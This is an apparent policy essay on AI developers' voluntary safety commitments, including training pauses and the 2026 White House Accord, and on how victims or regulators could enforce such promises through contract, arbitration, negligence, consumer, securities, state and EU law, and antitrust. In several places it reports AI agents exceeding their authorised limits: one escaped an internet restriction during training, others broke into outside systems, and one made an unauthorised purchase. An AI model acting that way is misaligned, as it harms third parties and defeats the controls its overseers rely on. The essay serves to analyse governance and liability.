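OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

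The companies lost time and probably money through these pauses, so the pauses are better evidence of caution than a written policy. They also show that a company can pause after dropping its promise to do so. But they came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself how much work to stop and when to start again. Governments and competitors could not have counted on the pauses in advance the way they could count on a treaty duty.

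### Letting outsiders in

In 2026, developers also made promises that would give outsiders more direct access to their models.

In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting system at the White House in early August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that a developer could give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch, during which the company's own staff would have limited access to it.

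The government chose not to publish the rules. According to Nolan's sources, the system covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. The system appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without clear, published rules, the public cannot check which models a company should submit or whether it has submitted them.

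The companies went further in September. In an essay published on the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

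An evaluator working inside a company could learn things that Wang and colleagues could not, such as whether the company really limits access to its model weights. How much the public would benefit depends on what the evaluators can see, whether they may publish bad news and who can dismiss them. The companies announced these two policies within days of each other, but both are still unilateral.

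Coordinating the pace of development may be harder. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is a one-page joint declaration, plus a page of signatures.

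The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
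3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system, receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The reference to hacking followed incidents at three of the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing.

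The external auditor and the board committee address the lack of independent oversight, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the safety policies. But the Accord lets each company choose its auditor and, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, sets no common testing method. It also imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

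Suppose an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed one in five attempts by its AI agents to get into outside systems. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixed it. The Accord would not require the company to withdraw the agents in the meantime or to tell their users. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, under which a company should not deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its own threshold.

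The Accord also has fewer signatories than the earlier declarations, and no Chinese company signed it. Hindustan Times reported that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense over time to turn its measures into law, but that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

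### What has happened since the Accord

By early December, the main sign of progress was a timetable. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attending for xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates announced by the White House:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
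- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates are useful because most earlier promises had none, and the one deadline in the Seoul commitments seems to have prompted several companies to act. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, or whether Meta is doing more than before. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so a company could meet part of the Accord by giving an existing team a new task.

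A separate government report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February. It will come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October.

### Did a similar promise change the chemical industry?

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the White House commitments had changed what companies did, because they scored only companies that had signed, and only once, and so had nothing to compare the results with. A study of the chemical industry was better designed to answer that question.

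In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later introduced Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety, health and pollution. Companies had to adopt the codes to belong to the association, but those that neglected them faced no explicit sanctions.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, a period that began before the programme did. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American plants release. They gave more weight to more harmful chemicals and adjusted for each plant's size and industry.

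Members did not improve faster than non-members. Relative to other companies in the same line of business, they improved more slowly.

This does not show that Responsible Care caused pollution. Companies with poor records had more to gain from a better reputation, so they may have had more reason to join, and they may also have found it harder to improve. But the result is a reason not to treat membership as evidence of good conduct, since a company can benefit from the reputation without doing the work if the programme has no penalties.

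Wang and colleagues found that AI developers in the industry's association scored better than the others, but their study measured what companies disclosed. King and Lenox measured plants' emissions, which they could do because federal law required the plants to report them, whatever the companies had promised. The AI industry has no comparable public record of, for example, how often each company's agents get into systems without permission. Until it does, researchers will find it hard to run the same test on the Accord.

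TOVALOP suggests that an agreement can work without much punishment by its own members, because insurers and customers gave tanker owners strong reasons to join. Responsible Care had less of this outside support, and the Seoul commitments and the Accord have little so far.

### No promise to pay victims

None of these promises would help someone recover a loss. In August 2026, for example, it emerged that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a security test. An outside contractor had set up the test incorrectly, giving the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in the other company's service and made unauthorised changes, according to a report by The Information that Nolan cites.

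Suppose that company spent $2 million on repairs and lost customers while its service was down. It could ask Meta or the contractor for compensation, or sue them under national law. But it could not base a claim on the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or Meta's safety policy, because none of them covers compensation. The Accord, which Meta signed the following month, would not have helped either. It commits Meta to preventing this kind of break-in but leaves open who pays if prevention fails.

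The 2023 commitments mention money only as a reward for people who find weaknesses in AI systems. Under them, a researcher who warned Meta about a fault in its model might be paid, but a company harmed by the same fault would have no claim to compensation.

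## Who could make a developer keep its promise?

Suppose an American AI developer promises, "We will pay for damage our model causes abroad." One of its AI agents then breaks into a Kenyan hospital's computer system, costing the hospital $3 million in repairs and lost income. If the developer refuses to pay, the hospital's options depend mainly on the legal form of the promise.

The table shows who could act if the developer broke this promise or made a false or empty promise about safety.

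| Form of promise | Who could act | Where | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Usually nobody, on the promise alone | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Contract among developers that excludes victims | Another developer | The court or tribunal named in the contract | Possibly an order to pay the hospital |
| Contract or deed that gives victims rights | The hospital | The court or tribunal named in the document | Its losses, up to any liability limit |
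| Statement that misleads consumers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a US state | United States | Usually an order to stop |
| Statement that misleads investors | Investors or the securities regulator | United States | Investors' losses, or a penalty |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | California | Up to $1 million per violation, for the state |
| Safety measures under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | EU | A fine, or limits on selling the model |

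### When a published promise is binding

In England and the United States, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives or does something in return. The promise must also be clear enough for a court to apply, and the company must appear to have meant it to be legally binding.

A promise to the general public can meet these conditions. In the 1890s, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product, caught influenza and sued. The English Court of Appeal ordered the company to pay because she had accepted its offer by using the product as directed.

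The Kenyan hospital gave nothing in return for the developer's promise, so it would probably have no contract. A paying customer would have a better case if the developer had put the promise in its terms of service. But those terms usually limit what the developer owes, and most victims of a rogue AI agent would not be customers.

A developer could bind itself with a deed, a formal document that is binding under English law even if the developer gets nothing in return. If the deed promised payment to a defined group, such as anyone outside the United States whose computers the company's agents damaged, members of that group could generally enforce it. The developer could also give up its right to cancel the deed for a fixed period, such as five years. A single company can therefore make a promise that it cannot change by itself, but none of the AI promises made since 2023 took this form.

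### When an outsider can enforce a contract

If several developers made the promise to one another in a contract, the hospital would not be a party to it and could sue only if the law treated it as a third-party beneficiary.

In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives outsiders this right if the contract expressly says that they may enforce it. They also have it if a term is meant to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract must identify them by name, class or description, but they do not have to exist when the companies sign. A hospital built in 2030 could therefore enforce a contract signed in 2027.

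Companies can easily avoid this by adding a sentence that excludes outsiders. CRISTAL's oil companies, for example, owed duties only to one another and to the company that ran their fund.

American courts similarly ask whether the parties intended to benefit the outsider or whether the outsider would benefit only by chance. They also look closely at what the company promised. Walmart's supply contracts required its suppliers to follow a code of conduct on pay and working conditions. Workers from suppliers' factories in Bangladesh, China and three other countries sued, arguing that Walmart had promised to monitor those factories. In 2009, a US appeals court rejected the claim because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to do so.

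The same problem could arise with AI if a developer says only that it "may compensate" victims, because that leaves it free not to. A court would have something to enforce if the developer said it "will compensate any person who suffers damage".

If the contract excluded the hospital, another developer could still sue. But damages normally cover only the claimant's own loss, and a competitor loses nothing when a Kenyan hospital goes unpaid. An English court can instead order the company to do what it promised. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man sold his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to make the payments.

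The widow could sue because she was administering her husband's estate. The hospital would need a competitor to spend its own money on a lawsuit for a stranger's benefit, and that competitor might also worry about being sued next.

### Enforcing an award in another country

An agreement among developers could send disputes to arbitration instead of court. Arbitration would help the hospital most if it won its case but the developer kept its money in another country.

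The New York Convention of 1958 is a treaty on enforcing arbitration awards across borders. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United States, China and Kenya. If a tribunal in London ordered the developer to pay $3 million, the hospital could take the award to a court in California, which would have to enforce it without rehearing the case.

The developer could object only on limited grounds. For example, it could argue that:

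- there was no valid agreement to arbitrate
- it did not have proper notice of the case or a chance to present its defence
- the tribunal decided something outside the agreement
- a court in England had set the award aside
- enforcement would be against US public policy.

The best legal argument for a binding private agreement is that the United States and China have both joined a treaty that would make their courts enforce a developer's promise to pay, even though neither has duties under a treaty on AI liability.

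The first complication is that arbitration requires consent from both sides. The hospital never agreed to arbitrate with the developer, so the developers' contract would have to contain a standing offer to arbitrate, which any victim could accept by filing a claim. The seed companies' Compact makes a similar offer to governments.

Second, the United States and China apply the convention only to disputes their own laws treat as commercial. A dispute between a company and a hospital it has never dealt with might not qualify. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, a set of procedures published in 2019, address this by having both sides agree that their dispute is commercial. AI developers could copy that wording, though a court could still disagree.

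### How unions enforced the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined.

The brands promised to require their suppliers to accept independent inspections and fix dangerous faults by set deadlines. They also promised to negotiate prices that would let the factories afford the repairs. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, signed the contract alongside the brands, so the federations could enforce it themselves without relying on the law of third-party beneficiaries.

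Disputes went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats and a neutral chair provided by the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to arbitration, and the contract provided for enforcing the award under the New York Convention.

In 2016, the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time or helped make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the unions had not completed the steps required before arbitration, but in September 2017 the tribunal allowed the cases to continue.

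Both brands settled before the tribunal decided the main claims. The first settlement, in December 2017, was confidential. The second, announced in January 2018, was for $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund run by the unions to support supply-chain workers. The repair money averaged less than $13,400 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. The names of both brands remained confidential.

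These cases show that the threat of arbitration can make a large company pay for breaking a commitment to prevent harm. The unions never had an award to enforce, so the cases didn't test how well the New York Convention would have worked. The settlements did not compensate people injured at Rana Plaza, who had to rely on a separate fund of about $30 million.

An AI agreement would need someone to enforce it, as the unions did with the Accord. The unions had lawyers, money and members in the industry, and the Accord's inspectors published reports showing which factories had missed their deadlines. A hospital hit by a single cyberattack has few of these advantages. Developers could invite an insurer, an international consumer group or several governments to sign the contract with them, but these signatories would need regular access to information about each company's conduct. Otherwise, they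 could sue only after an incident had become public.

### Suing for negligence without a promise

The hospital could also sue the developer for negligence, without needing a promise or contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law, companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to people they might foreseeably harm. In one of its examples, a user tells an AI model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. The developer might be liable if it should have foreseen the danger and taken precautions.

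Safety promises can help as evidence in negligence cases. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. If every major developer blocked its agents' internet access during security tests, a company that didn't would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic Liability* and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in this way. They also note that a company cannot always defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else does. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time didn't have one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

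A standard has only limited legal force. It may help the hospital prove that the developer was careless, but the hospital must still prove that the carelessness caused its losses, which is harder when other companies contributed to the system. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that victims cannot recover more than a company has, and that courts sometimes limit liability for very large disasters. They conclude that negligence law can supplement regulation but should not replace it.

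The hospital might also struggle to get an American court to hear the case. US judges can dismiss a claim if a foreign court is better placed to decide it. In 1986, a US judge dismissed claims by victims of the Bhopal gas leak for this reason, leaving them to be heard in India. A contract that named a court or tribunal would avoid much of the argument over where the case belongs.

### Misleading consumers

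In the United States, the FTC can act against companies that make false promises to consumers. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. In a proposed policy from July 2026, the FTC said AI products were not exempt, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

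The article *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* applies this to the White House commitments of 2023. Senior executives publicly endorsed the commitments, so the FTC could challenge a company whose conduct showed that its statements were misleading. US states have almost identical powers. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, has suggested that the White House Accord of 2026 might also be enforceable.

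This works best for statements that someone can check. If a developer told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC would have a strong case. A company that promised to "ensure" good behaviour and then suffered an incident could argue that it had tried. Holland & Knight (2026) find that the FTC still pursues concrete false claims about what AI products can do. But the agency has become more reluctant to restrict a product just because someone might misuse it. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could have used to generate fake reviews.

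Critics usually object that the remedy is weak. For a first offence, the FTC normally orders the company to stop, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to an order about its privacy promises in 2011 and paid no fine. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds for consumers, although the agency can still seek them through a slower procedure if the company was dishonest.

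The FTC Act covers some harm abroad. It applies to deception that involves important conduct in the United States, and the FTC can seek compensation for foreign victims. But the Kenyan hospital was harmed by a break-in, not a misleading advertisement. The hospital itself also cannot sue under section 5, so it would have to persuade the FTC to act. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that Trump sets AI policy for the federal government, according to The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. An administration that opposes international rules on AI may not prioritize the hospital's claim.

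### Misleading investors

Investors have stronger rights than consumers because they can sue under federal securities law themselves. They must normally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that the false statement caused them to lose money. Vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" are rarely enough.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. If the registration document contains an important false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A specific safety statement in the final version would therefore carry more legal risk than the same words in a blog post.

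Suppose a developer's registration document falsely said that outside evaluators had full access to its models. One of its AI agents then caused damage at a hospital in Kenya, the evaluators revealed the false statement, and the share price fell by 20%. A Kenyan pension fund that had bought the shares in New York could sue for its losses under US securities law, which protects foreigners who invest in the United States. The hospital could not, because that law does not protect foreigners harmed by an American company's products.

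### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If a framework said that outsiders would test every new model before release and the company skipped the tests, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. The law also prohibits false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

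A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any significant change within 30 days and explain it. This should discourage the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy when it published a framework for the California law.

Some of the harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent could happen abroad, because the law does not require the victims to be in California. A framework must deal with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The $3 million loss at the hospital would be far too small to count. Even after a disaster in Kenya, any penalty would go to California.

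Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, SB 315, which adds an audit requirement. Audits matter because a state cannot punish a company for ignoring its framework if nobody finds out.

Congress may replace these laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. It would turn the state laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A revised outline from 19 November would generally let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal rules, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

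The EU has a similar arrangement with larger penalties. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

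A Kenyan hospital might benefit indirectly, since a developer that improves its safeguards for Europe will often use them everywhere. But the Act focuses on risks to the EU and gives the hospital no right to compensation. Even if a developer wrote its promise to pay foreign victims into its Californian and European safety documents, the hospital could not use either law to collect the money.

### When an agreement among competitors is illegal

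A contract can solve these problems only if the developers can lawfully sign it. They are competitors, and competition law restricts what competitors may agree to.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output with no other purpose, as automatically illegal. For others, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Anyone who suffers a financial loss from an illegal agreement can usually sue for three times that loss.

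In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement may still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it produces benefits, such as better products
- consumers get a fair share of those benefits
- the restrictions are necessary to achieve them
- it leaves enough competition in the market.

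If it does not, the restriction is void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Article 101 can apply to American companies if their agreement affects the European market.

Safety is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

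### Sharing costs and slowing down

Three AI developers could make two agreements. In the first, each promises to pay for damage caused by its own models, and the other two guarantee the payment. In the second, all three promise not to train a model above a certain size before 2028.

The first agreement leaves each company free to decide what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. The second limits what the companies produce, and a court might find it illegal without considering how dangerous the models were.

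Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" includes ideas much closer to the second agreement. Holland & Knight list possible limits on the computing power used for training, on how companies carry out training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. They suggest a court would look more favourably on companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

The tanker industry has a useful precedent for sharing liability. The P&I clubs, which insured most of the world's ocean-going ships, had agreed to share very large claims. In 1999, the European Commission concluded that this claims-sharing did not restrict competition because no club could have offered as much cover alone. It was more critical of rules limiting how the clubs competed for one another's members, and approved those rules only after the clubs changed them.

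The same argument would support an AI fund for disasters too costly for one developer to cover. The argument would be weaker for small claims, which a company like Google could easily pay alone.

A liability agreement could still break the law through its other terms, such as one setting how much developers add to their prices to cover the cost. Developers would also have to be careful about how others are pressed to join. Tanker owners joined TOVALOP partly because charterers and insurers insisted on it, but if Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed not to rent computing power to any developer outside an AI agreement, a court might consider that an illegal boycott. Each company would be safer deciding on its own. A government could also require developers to join, as the United Kingdom does for offshore oil operators.

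### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, leaving subscribers with less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

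The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement, which could be difficult because Musk's entire response was "Dario is right." Outlook India points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. A company that says it likes an idea has not necessarily promised its competitors anything. But turning the idea into a contract would be risky, because a signed document would give the plaintiffs evidence of an agreement.

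### Do developers need an exemption?

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already secured a smaller exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the proposal, by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. In late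 November, Congress had still not passed the bill, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption.

The best argument for an exemption is that no company wants to slow down alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. If development is moving too fast for safety work to keep up, a law that stops companies from slowing down together could make everyone less safe.

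Many competition officials disagree. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption, since both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that competition law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said his company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

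This view has some official support. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. AI developers could probably exchange information about a dangerous fault in their models on the same basis.

But the two sides are partly talking about different things. Lehane was discussing safety talks, and the 2014 statement covers technical information. Neither shows that companies can legally agree to delay their models. When officials say no exemption is necessary, they may mean that useful cooperation is already legal, or that a coordinated slowdown should remain illegal. If they mean the latter, Amodei's problem remains unsolved unless governments slow development themselves.

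The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One argued that regulation would be better than either because the major developers had already shown that they lacked incentives to protect the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not attach names to the answers, so the answers are a range of informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

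Companies have little guidance on cooperating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A law on joint research offers what Holland & Knight describe as only partial protection.

Developers that wanted to share liability could send the Justice Department a draft contract and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter might persuade a judge, but it would not stop subscribers or US states from suing. Congress could protect the companies from those lawsuits with an exemption, but the European Commission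 could still act against them.

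## What would a liability agreement among AI developers have to contain?

Developers would have to agree on who joins, which harms the agreement covers, what a victim must prove, whether liability depends on fault, how much members owe, where the money comes from, who can claim and how a member can leave. They could probably share the cost of damage without breaking competition law, as long as each company remained free to decide what to build and when to release it.

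Tanker owners and oil companies settled the same points, but several would be harder for AI developers to settle. Many firms contribute to one AI system, users can misuse it, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. A single disaster could also cost more than the responsible company owns.

### Members

Developers would need to decide whether businesses that build products on their models can join the agreement. Those businesses may already have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Haykel notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

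Thousands of businesses use AI in this way, too many to sign one contract. It would be simpler to admit only frontier developers and have them pay even when another firm deployed the model. The nuclear treaties similarly channel liability to reactor operators.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would assign liability by statute. Frontier developers, defined partly by the computing power they use for training, would be liable for catastrophic harm. Businesses that use or resell their models, cloud providers and ordinary users would not. If one developer trained a model and another modified it, a victim could claim the full amount from either. The two developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

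Tran writes that Germany and Austria objected to channelling when states drafted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, because if the operator always pays, another company whose carelessness caused the accident may escape liability. The AI equivalent might be a clinic that let an AI agent set drug doses despite the developer's warnings. The agreement could require the developer to compensate the patient but let it recover the money from the clinic. Members should limit that right to serious misconduct, since developers already use their contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the models.

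### Covered harm

A statute that adds to existing law can reasonably apply only to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's bill requires at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illnesses
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that uses a similar threshold to decide when the government could halt a model. The model would have to pose a risk of $1 billion in damage or of 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

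The Kenyan hospital's $3 million loss to a rogue agent would fall far below these amounts. A contract that covered only catastrophes might pay no one for decades, so members would do better to start with harm that is easy to measure and set no minimum. They could cover injuries, damage to property and data, and income lost while a victim's systems were down.

False statements by chatbots are harder to include. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It alleges that an AI summary in Google's search results contained a false report of a state lawsuit against it, which cost it $25 million in sales in 2024, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. If the agreement covered such losses, members could face claims from anyone a chatbot had described wrongly, but without that coverage Wolf River would still have to rely on the courts.

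Members would also have to decide whether to cover harm from misuse. CRISTAL excluded sabotage by outsiders. If AI developers did the same, people harmed when criminals used a model to shut down a power grid would get no compensation, even though developers' safety policies are largely about preventing such attacks. Tran notes that terrorism does not excuse an operator from liability under the nuclear treaties.

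Few developers would sign an agreement that made them pay for every fraud in which someone used a chatbot. As a compromise, the agreement could cover a fixed list of serious misuses, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The list should be in the agreement itself, because if it depended on each company's safety policy, a company could reduce what it owed by rewriting its policy.

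### Copied models

Unlike a tanker owner, which knows where its ships are, a developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot know who has copied it, stop someone from removing its safeguards or recall it after an accident.

The agreement would have to specify whether, and for how long, developers are liable for models whose weights they publish. If it excluded these models, a company could avoid most of its obligations by publishing its weights. If it covered them indefinitely, insurers would struggle to price the liability. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release.

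Suppose a developer published a model in March 2027 and someone used a modified copy in an attack. Victims could claim compensation if the attack happened in January 2032, but not if it happened in April 2032. The cut-off is arbitrary, since an old model can still be dangerous, but it gives the developer and its insurer a date when their liability ends.

### Proof of cause

Most of the evidence about an AI incident may be in the developer's own records, whereas investigators of an oil spill can often match the oil to a ship's cargo by chemical analysis.

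Without access to the developer's logs, a hospital could rarely meet the standard of proof in the seed companies' Compact. Under a fairer rule, the victim would have to show that a member's model was probably involved, and the member would then have to give its logs to an independent examiner. If the member had not kept them, the tribunal would presume that its model was responsible. Tran notes that recent reforms and proposals on AI liability also shift part of the burden of proof to developers and the businesses that use their models.

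An examiner might sometimes conclude that several members' agents were involved but be unable to separate their effects. The members could promise to pay such claims jointly, since a victim should not lose compensation because the members' systems are hard to tell apart. This would not help much with open-weight models, because a criminal who runs a copy on a private computer may leave no logs.

### Fault

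Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers should be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Developers can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost, especially as their models act with less human control. They also expose the public to far more risk than the public creates for them. Strict liability should also lead to more predictable results and less litigation.

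Haykel recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases had failed. If an agent had wrongly spent $3 million, a rule based on fault would lead to a long argument about whether the safeguards were good enough. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the agent made the purchase and that this caused the loss. The developer could still argue that the victim had made the loss worse.

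Tran's concerns about strict liability are that developers may be unable to prevent some unpredictable harm and that the cost could slow the industry. Both are weaker for a contract than for a statute, because the developers themselves would choose the liability limit.

Trout also wants this liability to be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer. That would reduce litigation and make it easier for insurers to calculate their maximum loss. But a contract among developers cannot stop people who haven't signed it from suing someone else. Developers could only offer victims a choice between accepting payment in full settlement and going to court.

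### The liability limit

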